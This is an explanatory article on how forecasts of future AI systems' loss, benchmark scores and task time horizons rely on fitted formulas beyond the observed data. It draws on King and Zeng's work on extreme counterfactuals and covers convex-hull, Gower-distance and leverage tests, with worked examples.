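# How to tell when forecasts about future AI systems go beyond the observed data

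## What a forecast about a future AI system is made of

AI developers, governments and outside researchers often need to know what an AI system will be able to do before anyone has built it. A company about to use months of computing time on one training run wants to estimate how good the result will be. A government writing safety rules wants to know when systems will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters usually measure existing systems, fit a formula to the measurements, and use it to calculate a value for the future system from its size or release date.

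A formula of this kind always returns a number, but it is hard to tell whether the measurements support that number or it comes mostly from the formula's chosen shape. The usual error bars do little to distinguish these cases.

### The quantities involved

Most of these forecasts concern large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text. Such a system contains billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and training consists of adjusting them as the system processes text. Developers cut the text into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one, and measure the amount of training data in tokens. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For designs in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a good approximation is

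C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. GPT-3, a system that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Loss* measures how badly the system predicts. Before each token, the system assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average, over a large body of text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 1.97 means that the system typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, since e^−1.97 ≈ 0.14. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and so carries the same information. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training as building a compressor, because a program that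 predicts text well can also store it in less space.

Developers usually measure loss after pretraining, the long first stage in which the system only predicts text. They then train the system further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems or writing working code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a system will be after pretraining, and points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

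People who use AI systems care more about how well they perform tasks than about their loss. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a system's *benchmark score* is normally the share it gets right. This kind of performance is usually called *downstream performance* to distinguish it from training loss.

### Three kinds of forecast

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates loss to parameters, tokens or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 systems, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with more than 16 billion, gave each somewhere between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text, and proposed

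L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having finitely many parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. Both terms are power laws, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies A/N^α by the same factor, 10^−α.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the five constants to 240 of those runs, reconstructed from a published figure, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, anyone can make a forecast on a pocket calculator. Chinchilla, the system Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty is 0.075. Adding both to E gives a predicted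 loss of 1.97. The predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher, an earlier system with four times the parameters, about a fifth of the training text and a similar compute budget.

The same formula also gives a predicted loss for much larger models. With ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its tokens, the loss is 1.89. With a thousand times as many of each, which would take a million times the compute, it is 1.83. In Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a summary of the refit, the researchers prefer this law to the other two methods in the original work because it gives a loss for any choice of N and D. This is convenient, but it also means the formula doesn't show where the training runs ended. Even the first of these forecasts, the one for Chinchilla, is beyond the largest runs in the fit.

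Forecasts of benchmark scores need a different shape, because a score cannot exceed 100% and on a multiple-choice exam rarely drops below what guessing would earn. The usual choice is an S-curve. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) contains a fit of this kind for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. With H for the height of the rise, the formula is

score = b + H / (1 + e^(−k(L − x₀)))

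Here b is the floor, x₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between its floor and its maximum, and k is the steepness, which is negative because scores rise as loss falls. Other researchers use the logarithm of compute in place of loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this for reinforcement learning, with a curve that rises slowly at low compute, then steeply, and then levels off. The two versions are closely related because, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes, if loss is a power law in compute, then log loss plotted against log compute is a straight line.

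Forecasters also chain the formulas together, and the resulting forecast depends on the assumptions behind each one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how Meta's researchers did this for Llama 3. They related training compute to the probability that a system gives the correct answer, then used an S-curve to convert that probability into accuracy.

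The last kind of forecast leaves out size and compute and uses the calendar. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the *time horizon* as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It is a measure of difficulty. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated horizons for leading systems released from 2019 to 2025 and fitted

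log(time horizon) = p + q × (release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, here 207 days. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times as long as o3's horizon. Reaching it would take six and a half doublings, or about 3.7 years at 207 days each. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for the month-long horizon. They called the extrapolation naive and warned that the trend might change and that their tasks might not represent real work.

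### Observations, functional form, persistence

These forecasts look quite different, but each combines observations of existing systems with two assumptions. The first is a *functional form*, the shape of the formula, such as a power law or an S-curve. The second is persistence, meaning that the relation found among the existing systems still holds for the new one.

| Forecast | Observations | Functional form | What has to persist |
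|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a larger system | Final losses of a few hundred training runs | A floor plus two power laws | The same floor and exponents at larger N and D |
| Benchmark score | Scores of existing systems, with their loss or compute | An S-curve | The same loss or compute still goes with the same score |
| Time horizon at a later date | Horizons and release dates of leading systems | A straight line in log horizon | The same doubling time |

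Observations are the easiest part of a forecast to check, since in principle somebody can repeat the measurement, but some are calculated rather than measured directly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* used the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate each system's loss from its parameters and tokens, so the loss data behind the paper's MMLU curve came from another formula. A time horizon is also read from a fitted curve.

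A forecaster can also check a functional form against data, but only within the measured range. The check is to plot the gaps between the formula and the observations and look for a pattern. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their law fitted runs below about 10^21 FLOP less well than larger ones, and that the best number of parameters for a given amount of compute curved slightly away from a pure power law. A curve this slight matters little within the measured range, but nobody can tell from those runs alone whether it continues, straightens out or gets worse at a thousand times more compute.

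Persistence, the assumption that a trend will continue beyond the observed data, can be checked only after the forecast, once the new system can be observed. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used training runs of 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP to choose the best size for a system trained with 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 190 times the compute of the largest run. They then trained Chinchilla on that budget, and it outperformed Gopher across a large range of tasks. This was good evidence that, at that budget, training a smaller system on more text was a better use of compute. But the evidence came only after they had used the compute, and it didn't test whether the trend would continue at 190 times that budget.

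A partial substitute is the *held-out test*, in which the forecaster fits the formula to the smaller or older systems and checks it against the larger or newer ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) recommends this test before anyone uses a fitted curve to allocate a larger budget. Passing is evidence that the relation held over an earlier step of a similar kind. The step to the future system may still differ, and Zhao and Ren treat a fitted exponent as valid only for the family of systems measured and the range of the fit. Changes in the training data or optimisation method can alter the curve itself.

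A recent case shows how abruptly a relation can end. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 systems going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined line segments to the figures by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the older line would have been badly wrong, despite more than three years of consistent data.

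### Why the error bars leave this out

Forecasters normally attach a confidence interval to their number, and readers tend to take it as the full range of what might happen. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, a 2006 paper by the political scientists King and Zeng, explains why the interval is narrower than that. Suppose an analyst fits a statistical model, meaning a formula together with assumptions about the noise around it, to US data on inflation and the president's approval rating. The analyst can give a fairly certain answer about how far approval would drop if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The analyst can just as easily use the same equation to get an answer for a rise of 200 points, with a confidence interval.

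The interval for 200 points will be wider but still far too narrow, because its calculation assumes that the equation fitted to ordinary inflation also describes an economy in ruins. King and Zeng say the interval correctly describes the uncertainty "conditional on the model", meaning the uncertainty if the chosen statistical model is true at the point in question. Such an error bar is a *conditional interval*. They illustrate the danger with a straight line and a quadratic curve that are indistinguishable within the range of the data. Further out, the quadratic runs far outside the straight line's confidence interval. If the quadratic is the true relation, the straight line's interval misses the truth, however carefully the analyst calculated it.

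Searching for the best-fitting formula does not solve this problem. King and Zeng observe that analysts write down a functional form as if it held everywhere, but can verify it only in or near the observed data. Far from that data, there are no observations to compare the candidate formulas with.

The bootstrap, a standard way to calculate intervals for AI forecasts, takes the form of the fitted equation as given. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the scaling law, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the results gave a standard error of 0.03 for the irreducible loss E. This standard error measures how much the estimate of E might vary with a different set of runs. But every refit used the same equation, a floor plus two power laws, so the spread doesn't reflect the possibility that loss follows some other curve at larger scale.

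Kwa and colleagues resampled their tasks and attempts 10,000 times and fitted a straight line each time, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. This calculation assumes that one slope fits the whole period from 2019 to 2025. When they used only systems from 2024, the same tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days, which is outside the interval. The system o3 was also above their long-run line, and they thought the trend might have sped up.

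There is no obvious point between 2 and 200 points of inflation at which the data stop supporting a forecast. King and Zeng ask about 10%, 20% and 30%, and one could ask the same about an AI system with ten, a hundred or ten thousand times the compute of any in the fit. A reader of such a forecast therefore has two questions. How can one tell, before the system exists, that the forecast rests on the formula rather than the observations? And how wide should the error bars be once they allow for the choice of formula? King and Zeng begin to answer the first question by proving that the further a prediction lies from the data, the more widely statistical models that fit the data equally well can disagree.

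## How distance from the data makes a forecast depend on its formula

A forecast needs no formula if a laboratory has already trained several systems with exactly the size, data and compute in question, because the average of their losses is a good estimate of the next system's loss. King and Zeng begin with this case and then consider points with no such repeats, where the estimate has to come from a formula. Any AI system larger than those in existence is such a point. They define *model dependence* at a point as the difference between the predictions of two statistical models that fit the data about equally well, and they prove an upper limit on it.

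### The proof

Let g₁ and g₂ be the two formulas, x the point of the forecast (for example, the compute of a planned system), and X* the centre of the data, or of a large cluster of data near x. The proof assumes that the two formulas give nearly the same value at X*, where observations are plentiful. They don't have to fit especially well, as long as they fit about equally well.

It also assumes that neither formula is infinitely steep. There must be finite numbers L₁ and L₂ (slopes here, not losses) such that

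|g₁(x) − g₁(X*)| ≤ L₁ |x − X*|

|g₂(x) − g₂(X*)| ≤ L₂ |x − X*|

Mathematicians call this the Lipschitz condition. With a single variable, it means that no straight line between two points on the graph of g₁ is steeper than L₁. Most commonly used formulas meet it over a limited range.

Now imagine walking from one prediction to the other by way of the data: back along g₁ from x to X*, across to g₂, and out along g₂ to x again. In symbols,

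g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X*)] + [g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)] + [g₂(X*) − g₂(x)]

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is never more than the sizes of its parts added together. Putting in the Lipschitz limits for the two stretches along the formulas gives

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) |x − X*| + |g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)|

The last term is close to zero by assumption, so the limit increases in proportion to distance. King and Zeng assume nothing about the noise, the fitting method or the quantity the formulas predict, so their result also covers rival formulas that nobody has thought of.

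A forecast farther from the data can depend more on its formula, but it doesn't have to. In the journal's abstract, King and Zeng write that inferences farther from the data "allow more model dependence". The paper's web page has the stronger wording "are more model-dependent", which their proof doesn't support because it gives only the maximum possible dependence. Two formulas may agree closely even far from the data, in which case the choice between them doesn't matter, though both could still be wrong.

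The proof also excludes formulas with jumps. If a benchmark score jumps from 20% to 70% at some amount of compute, no finite limit on the slope holds there. A formula that includes the jump can therefore give a different forecast from one that doesn't, even immediately after the last observation. King and Zeng make an exception for a jump that has its own variable, which for AI systems could be a yes-or-no variable for a new training method.

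### Two loss curves

Take two training runs, one with a loss of 2.7 and the other with 100 times the compute and a loss of 2.2. Set the smaller run's compute at 1, and let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute, so that each step of 1 in x is a tenfold increase. Many curves pass through both points. One has an irreducible loss, or floor, of 1.7, and its excess over the floor halves with every hundredfold increase in compute:

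loss = 1.7 + 2^(−x/2)

Another is a pure power law with no floor:

loss = 2.7 × (2.2/2.7)^(x/2)

| Compute | Loss with a floor of 1.7 | Loss with no floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.44 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.99 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 1.79 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.83 | 1.46 | 0.36 |

Between the two runs, the curves differ by at most about 0.03, but at a compute of 1,000,000 they differ by twelve times as much. This gap is nearly as large as the total improvement that the curve with a floor gives from compute 100 onwards. It corresponds to typically giving the right token a probability of 23% rather than 16%.

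The gap between the curves falls from 0.03 to zero between compute 10 and compute 100, where they cross, so it doesn't grow steadily with distance from the data. This is consistent with a proof that gives only a maximum for the gap.

That maximum is very loose here. The centre of the data is at compute 10, five tenfold steps from 1,000,000. Both curves are steepest at compute 1, where the curve with a floor falls by 0.347 per step and the pure power law by 0.276. The maximum is therefore 5 × (0.347 + 0.276) + 0.03, or about 3.1, which is more than the loss of the smallest system.

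The calculation uses the steepest slope everywhere, although both curves flatten out. It also adds the slopes as if one curve went up while the other went down, but both go down, so most of the movement cancels. For this pair, the gap never changes by more than 0.11 per step, and using that figure would cut the limit to about 0.6. But finding that figure requires both curves, and anyone who has both can subtract one from the other to get the gap directly. The limit also depends on the scale, and with raw compute instead of its logarithm, the same proof gives a limit of about 270,000. The proof is a good reason to measure how far a forecast lies from the data, but it doesn't produce a usable error bar.

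The choice of floor also changes the fitted exponent. With a floor of 1.7, the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^−0.15, while with no floor, the whole loss falls as C^−0.044. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily reduce an exponent to less than half its proper value.

### Could noise hide the difference?

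A third run at compute 10 might show which curve is right, depending on how much the loss varies between runs that differ only in their seed. The seed is a number that determines the random starting values of the parameters and the random order of the training text. Changing it changes the final loss slightly.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter system five times, with a different random seed each time. The standard deviation of the losses was 0.0027 at the best settings, and up to three times that when they adjusted the parameters in bigger steps or used less text for each adjustment. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter system trained on 200 million tokens. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*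 (2026) reports average gaps of at least 0.011 between pairs of runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.01, although the gaps are averaged over the whole of training.

All three runs in the example would have noise of this kind. With that noise included, the gap of 0.03 would exceed two standard errors if the standard deviation were below about 0.012. The measured standard deviations are lower, so if the floor is 1.7, a careful laboratory would probably notice that the pure power law is wrong.

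Closer curves would be much harder to tell apart. A curve with a floor of 1.4 can also pass through both original points, and at compute 10 it is only 0.013 away from the curve with a floor of 1.7. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0082, one run at each level of compute could not distinguish the two curves, yet their forecasts at compute 1,000,000 are 1.70 and 1.83. Even with a standard deviation of 0.0027, the runs could not distinguish a floor of 1.6 from one of 1.7, and the lower floor reduces the forecast by 0.05. For all of these curves, the gap at compute 1,000,000 is roughly ten times the gap at compute 10, so even a little noise in the data can change the forecast considerably. Zhao and Ren draw an error band that widens with distance in this way, but they hold the floor fixed and note that estimating it adds further uncertainty.

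The choice of training settings causes more variation than seeds do, because small systems are very sensitive to it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) drew settings at random for systems of 4 million parameters. Only 7.9% of the draws came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At roughly four characters to a token, that margin is 0.28 in the units used here, about nine times the gap between the example curves. When they tried 4 settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

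### Why the best-fitting formula is not enough

Comparing candidate formulas and keeping the one with the smallest errors is worthwhile. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla scaling law and a newer formula, Skaling, to the same runs. Skaling raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. The Chinchilla law's errors rose with the amount of data for small systems and fell with it for large ones. Skaling fitted better. On systems of 1.7 billion parameters, which they had kept out of both fits, its typical error was 0.0056, compared with 0.0174 for the Chinchilla law.

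But the two formulas also have very different floors, 1.03 for Skaling and 1.42 for the Chinchilla law, and the runs don't test either number directly. Ajroldi and colleagues derive a compute curve from Skaling on which loss would come within 0.1 of the floor only at about 10^33 FLOP, hundreds of billions of times the compute of their largest runs. They say that their laws extrapolated successfully over roughly a factor of ten, and that it is unclear whether the laws hold at much larger scales.

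Even a much better fit doesn't show that a formula holds outside the observed data. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves and found that, as the amount of data grew, the power laws had mean squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller. This is strong evidence against the exponential, but no evidence against a curve that follows a power law over the measured range and bends later. They also trained a small neural network to predict loss from model size and amount of data, and it was more accurate than the Chinchilla formula. Few forecasters would use the network to extrapolate, because nothing about a flexible network makes it continue a trend outside the range it was trained on.

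Two formulas can also fit the data about equally well and still lead to opposite decisions. King and Zeng, in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, a 2007 reply to critics, discuss a statistical model of United Nations peacekeeping after 122 civil wars. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis had built the model and found that peacekeeping helped most after short wars. King and Zeng added one term, so that the effect of peacekeeping could vary with the length of the war. In the new model, peacekeeping helped most after wars of ten years, and its effect after short wars was no longer statistically significant. Sambanis and Doyle pointed to a measure of fit on which the original model did better. King and Zeng answered that the software had calculated fourteen such measures, that the original did not do better on most of them, and that the evidence was not enough to choose between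 the two models.

Lourie and colleagues ran into the same problem when comparing two language model designs. Language models contain normalisation steps, which keep their internal numbers at a steady scale. A designer can put these steps before each block of calculation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They fitted scaling laws to systems of 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. The fitted laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, at scales beyond any they had tested, if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. Both versions did about equally well on the held-out systems, so they could not tell from this check which was right.

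In this case the rival formulas differed only in whether the floors had to be equal. Lourie and colleagues found that even a single formula gives unstable results far from the data. When they fitted the same scaling law to several independent samples of runs, the fits agreed near the data but had widely different floors.

### Better data, better theory or a different question

King and Zeng call the search for a better statistical model futile unless the researcher also has better data, better theory or a different question. This seems right for distant forecasts, but it goes a little too far for forecasts one step beyond the data, where Skaling did better.

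New observations are more useful when they are closer to the point being forecast, even if they don't reach it. In the example, the two curves differ by 0.07 at compute 1,000, more than twice their difference at compute 10. A run at compute 1,000 would use ten times as much compute as the largest existing run, but it would also shorten the remaining extrapolation from four tenfold steps to three. Extra runs in the middle of the existing range help less. In Lourie and colleagues' analysis, a run near the centre has less influence on a distant forecast than one near either end.

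It is often easier to change the question to one that stays closer to the data. When Lourie and colleagues chose between pre-norm and post-norm, they gave weight to the sizes they had trained, where pre-norm improved faster, and to the fact that post-norm was harder to tune at every stage. They did not try to settle which design has the lower floor. A company could likewise ask what ten times more compute will achieve, and leave 10,000 times for later. In their 2007 reply, King and Zeng add that a researcher can also keep the question and report how far the formulas disagree, or look for other consequences of a theory that are easier to check near the data.

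A good theory could justify forecasting much further from the data, but it would have to establish a lot. Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A comment on diagnostic tools for counterfactual inference*, argued from simulations that King and Zeng's practical tests of distance often warn of extrapolation when there is no risk of bias. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, concede that their tests can be too cautious for a researcher who knows the population that the data came from, the functional form, and that this form stays stable at the point of the forecast. They think researchers almost never know all three. They quote Mark Twain, who calculated from the Mississippi's recent shortening of 1.3 miles a year that the river must have been 1.3 million miles long a million years ago.

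Some loss is irreducible, so loss has a floor above zero and a pure power law cannot hold forever. This piece of theory narrows the forecast very little, because it doesn't specify how high the floor is. With a floor of 0.5, a curve through the two example runs gives a loss of 1.52 at compute 1,000,000, close to the 1.46 predicted with no floor. A useful theory has to specify the floor, or enough of the other constants for the data to determine it.

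In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that all current large language models share the same exponents: 1/3 for the amount of data, 1/3 for the number of parameters, and 1/6 for compute when developers divide it optimally between the two. They attribute these exponents to general features of the networks, such as the function that turns their outputs into probabilities. The coefficients and the floor must still be fitted to data. In the example, setting the exponent to 1/6 leaves only one curve that passes through both runs. It has a floor of 1.77 and gives a loss of 1.86 at compute 1,000,000. Seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.0082 would shift that forecast by only about 0.015. This precision depends entirely on the exponent, and using 1/10 instead of 1/6 changes the forecast to 1.69.

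In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use the text itself to calculate the exponent for data. They measure γ, which describes how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer, and β, which describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart. The exponent, γ/(2β), is 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Systems they trained on these texts improved at rates consistent with both figures.

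These exponents are about half of Liu and Gore's 1/3, and they vary with the text, whereas Liu and Gore expect the same exponent everywhere. Both theories could be right in different settings. Cagnetta and colleagues study systems limited only by the amount of text, while Liu and Gore derive their data exponent from the number of training steps in a single pass through the text. A forecaster would need to know which setting applies to the future system, and would still have to estimate the floor. Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory only over contexts of a few tens of tokens, so their experiments don't show whether it holds for the largest current systems, which train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of 100,000 or more.

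## Testing whether a forecast lies outside the data

The proof links the possible disagreement between formulas to distance from the data, but it doesn't provide a way to measure that distance. With a single variable, such as compute, a forecaster can look at the smallest and largest observed values. But AI systems differ in several ways at once, and checking each variable separately can miss that a system is far from the data.

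King and Zeng measure the distance in two ways, and neither needs a fitted formula. The forecaster only has to list the observed systems and choose the variables that describe them. A free program, *WhatIf* (2005), does both calculations.

### Is the target a weighted average of the data?

Take an invented example. A laboratory has trained three systems:

| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) |
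|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 |

The laboratory now wants to forecast the loss of a system with 5 billion parameters and 90 billion training tokens, or (5, 90) for short. Both numbers are within the observed ranges. But the laboratory has never trained a small system on a lot of text, so it has no observations of this combination.

The *convex hull* is the smallest convex region that contains all the observed points. With two variables, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points, which here is a triangle. *Interpolation* is prediction inside the hull, and *extrapolation* is prediction outside it.

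Nobody can draw the hull with more than three variables, and even listing its faces soon becomes impractical, because their number can grow roughly as n^(k/2) for n observations and k variables. King and Zeng write that researchers had rarely, if ever, attempted problems with more than eight or nine variables. Their solution avoids constructing the hull at all. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the observed points, so it is enough to find out whether suitable weights exist. For observed points x₁ to xₙ and a target x, the weights must satisfy

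w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = x

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

w₁, w₂, …, wₙ ≥ 0

This is a *linear programme*, a standard type of problem that involves finding the best solution that meets a set of linear conditions. King and Zeng only need to know whether any solution exists, so they give the computer nothing to optimise. It finds the answer in seconds, even with many variables. They later discovered that a mathematician named Kallay had published a related method in 1986.

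In the example, taking base-10 logarithms of both variables turns the three runs into (0, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 1), and the target into (0.70, 1.95). The only weights that satisfy the equations are 0.65, 0.95 and −0.60. Because one weight is negative, the target is outside the hull. At 5 billion parameters, the triangle extends only to about 22 billion tokens.

### How much of the data is nearby?

A yes-or-no answer leaves out how far away the target is. For that, King and Zeng adapt a measure by the statistician John Gower. The *Gower distance* between two points is the average difference between them over all variables, each divided by that variable's observed range:

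G = (1/K) × (|difference in variable 1| / range 1 + … + |difference in variable K| / range K)

A distance of 0 means the points are identical, and a distance of 0.3 means the gap between them is 30% of the way across the data.

On log scales, the planned system (5, 90) differs from the run (1, 10) by 0.70 in parameters, out of a range of 2, and by 0.95 in tokens, out of a range of 1. Dividing each difference by its range gives 0.35 and 0.95, and their average, 0.65, is the distance between the two. The same calculation gives a distance of 0.35 to the run (100, 100) and 0.80 to the run (100, 10). The nearest run is therefore (100, 100), which has twenty times as many parameters as the planned system.

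A target is always outside the hull if its Gower distance to any observed point is greater than 1. It can also be outside when the distances are below 1, as all three are here. A target inside the hull can still be far from every observation. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that predicting such a case can be harder than predicting one just outside the hull with observations close by. This is a good reason to use both measures.

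King and Zeng summarise the distances as the share of observations within one *geometric variability* of the target, which they describe as roughly the average distance among all pairs of observations. In the example, the three pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0.5 apart. The average is 0.67, so two of the three runs would count as near. But their footnote defines geometric variability as a generalised variance, and a variance is half the average squared difference between pairs. If the Gower distance is treated as the squared difference, as they treat it, the geometric variability is at most 0.33 and no run counts as near.

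The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and King and Zeng mention 1.5 or 2 geometric variabilities as looser alternatives. When there is room, they prefer a graph of the share of observations within each distance. A forecaster with data on only a few AI systems can list the distances instead.

### What the tests found in political science

King and Zeng tried both measures on the question of how democracy affects a country, which political scientists had studied for half a century. They used data from the State Failure Task Force, a research project on the collapse of governments. Each observation was one country in one year. The variables were the type of government, trade openness, infant mortality, the share of the population in the military, population density and the effectiveness of the legislature.

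The first four cases tested had answers that seemed obvious. Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, were outside the convex hull of the data, because no country resembling either one in other respects had the type of government imagined for it. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 were both inside. About a quarter of the observations were within a Gower distance of 0.1 of the imagined Hungary, and almost none were that close to the imagined Saudi Arabia. For comparison, the geometric variability of the data was 0.12.

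They then switched the type of government in 5,814 country-years, turning every autocracy into a full democracy and every full democracy into an autocracy. Only 28.4% of the resulting cases were inside the hull. The figure was 53.1% for democracies turned into autocracies and 17.6% for autocracies turned into democracies.

A less drastic change, from autocracy to partial democracy, left 61.8% inside. But on average, only 4.2% of the observations were within 0.1 of each imagined case. A study with more than 5,000 observations might still have relatively few that are relevant to its question.

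The tests use only the explanatory variables, so these figures are the same whether a researcher wants to predict war, growth or anything else. They show that many published conclusions about democracy relied on a statistical model for cases where nobody had checked it against data. This doesn't mean that any of the conclusions were wrong.

### Leverage

Many statistics packages already calculate a third measure of distance, called *leverage*. In a linear regression, let X be a table with one row for each observation, containing a 1 and the values of the variables, and let x₀ be the same kind of row for the target. The leverage of the target is

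h = x₀(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ᵀ

The variance of the regression's estimate at the target equals the target's leverage, h, multiplied by the variance of the noise. *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* (Conn, Johnson and Boveng, 2015) describes a test based on work by the statistician R. D. Cook. The analyst calculates the leverage of every observation and treats the target as an extrapolation if its leverage is higher than all of theirs.

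Suppose the laboratory fits loss as a linear function of log parameters and log tokens. Three coefficients fit three runs exactly, so each run has a leverage of 1. The target's leverage is the sum of the squares of the weights from the hull test, 0.65² + 0.95² + 0.60², or about 1.7. This is larger than 1, so the target is an extrapolation by this test too.

Some fields use a fixed threshold instead. *Determinants of protein corona adsorption and abundance revealed by interpretable machine learning*, a study of nanoparticles, uses 3(p + 1)/n for p variables and n observations, which is three times the average leverage. With two variables and three runs, the threshold is 3, and the target's leverage is well below it. Comparing the target with the largest observed leverage seems safer when the data cover few AI systems.

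Leverage depends on the formula, whereas the hull test and Gower distance depend only on the variables. Conn and colleagues show that when the formula is a straight line in one variable, the leverage test flags only points beyond the ends of the data. With a quadratic, it can also flag points in a wide gap between observations.

Leverage also leaves out the error from a wrong formula. A leverage of 1.70 gives the estimate a standard error 1.3 times the noise of a single run. If that noise were 0.0082, the highest seed noise at a single scale reported earlier, the standard error would be 0.011. An interval based on this standard error is correct only if the flat surface extends to small systems trained on a lot of text.

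Conn and colleagues extend the method to other formulas by comparing the variance of predictions. This comparison can mislead when the formula is an S-curve. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* warns that for outcomes with fixed limits, the predicted variance shrinks as the prediction approaches a limit, so an extreme extrapolation can look unusually safe. A forecast that a much larger AI system will score 99% on a benchmark has this problem. A forecaster can avoid it by measuring how far the inputs, such as log compute, are from those in the observed data, and ignoring how narrow the predicted range of scores is.

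### Logarithms or raw numbers

The example so far has used logarithms, which can change whether a system is inside the hull. A different planned system, with 25 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, has weights of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 on log axes, so it is inside. On raw axes, the weights are 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09, so it is outside.

A third choice is to use the two quantities that the Chinchilla scaling law adds together, which are proportional to 1/N^0.35 and 1/D^0.37 with Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents. For a system with 25 billion parameters, the upper edge of the hull is in a different place on each set of axes:

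| Axes | Largest number of tokens inside the hull |
|---|---|
| Raw parameters and tokens | 32 billion |
| Logarithms | 50 billion |
| The Chinchilla law's own terms | 60 billion |

For scaling laws, logarithms are usually the best default. Developers tend to choose sizes by multiplying, so raw axes crowd most of their runs into one corner. A power law is also extremely steep at the small end of a raw scale, which is why the limit in King and Zeng's proof was enormous with raw compute. Zhao and Ren find that uncertainty about a scaling law's exponent makes a forecast more uncertain in proportion to its logarithmic distance from the small runs.

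Another reason to use log axes is that the result is the same whether the forecaster describes the runs by parameters and tokens or by parameters and compute. Compute is about 6ND, so log compute is log parameters plus log tokens plus a constant. Replacing tokens with compute therefore slants the triangle on log axes but never moves a point across its edge. The test is hard to trust on raw axes because its result can change when the systems haven't. For example, the planned system (25, 40) is outside the hull when the variables are parameters and tokens, but inside when they are parameters and compute.

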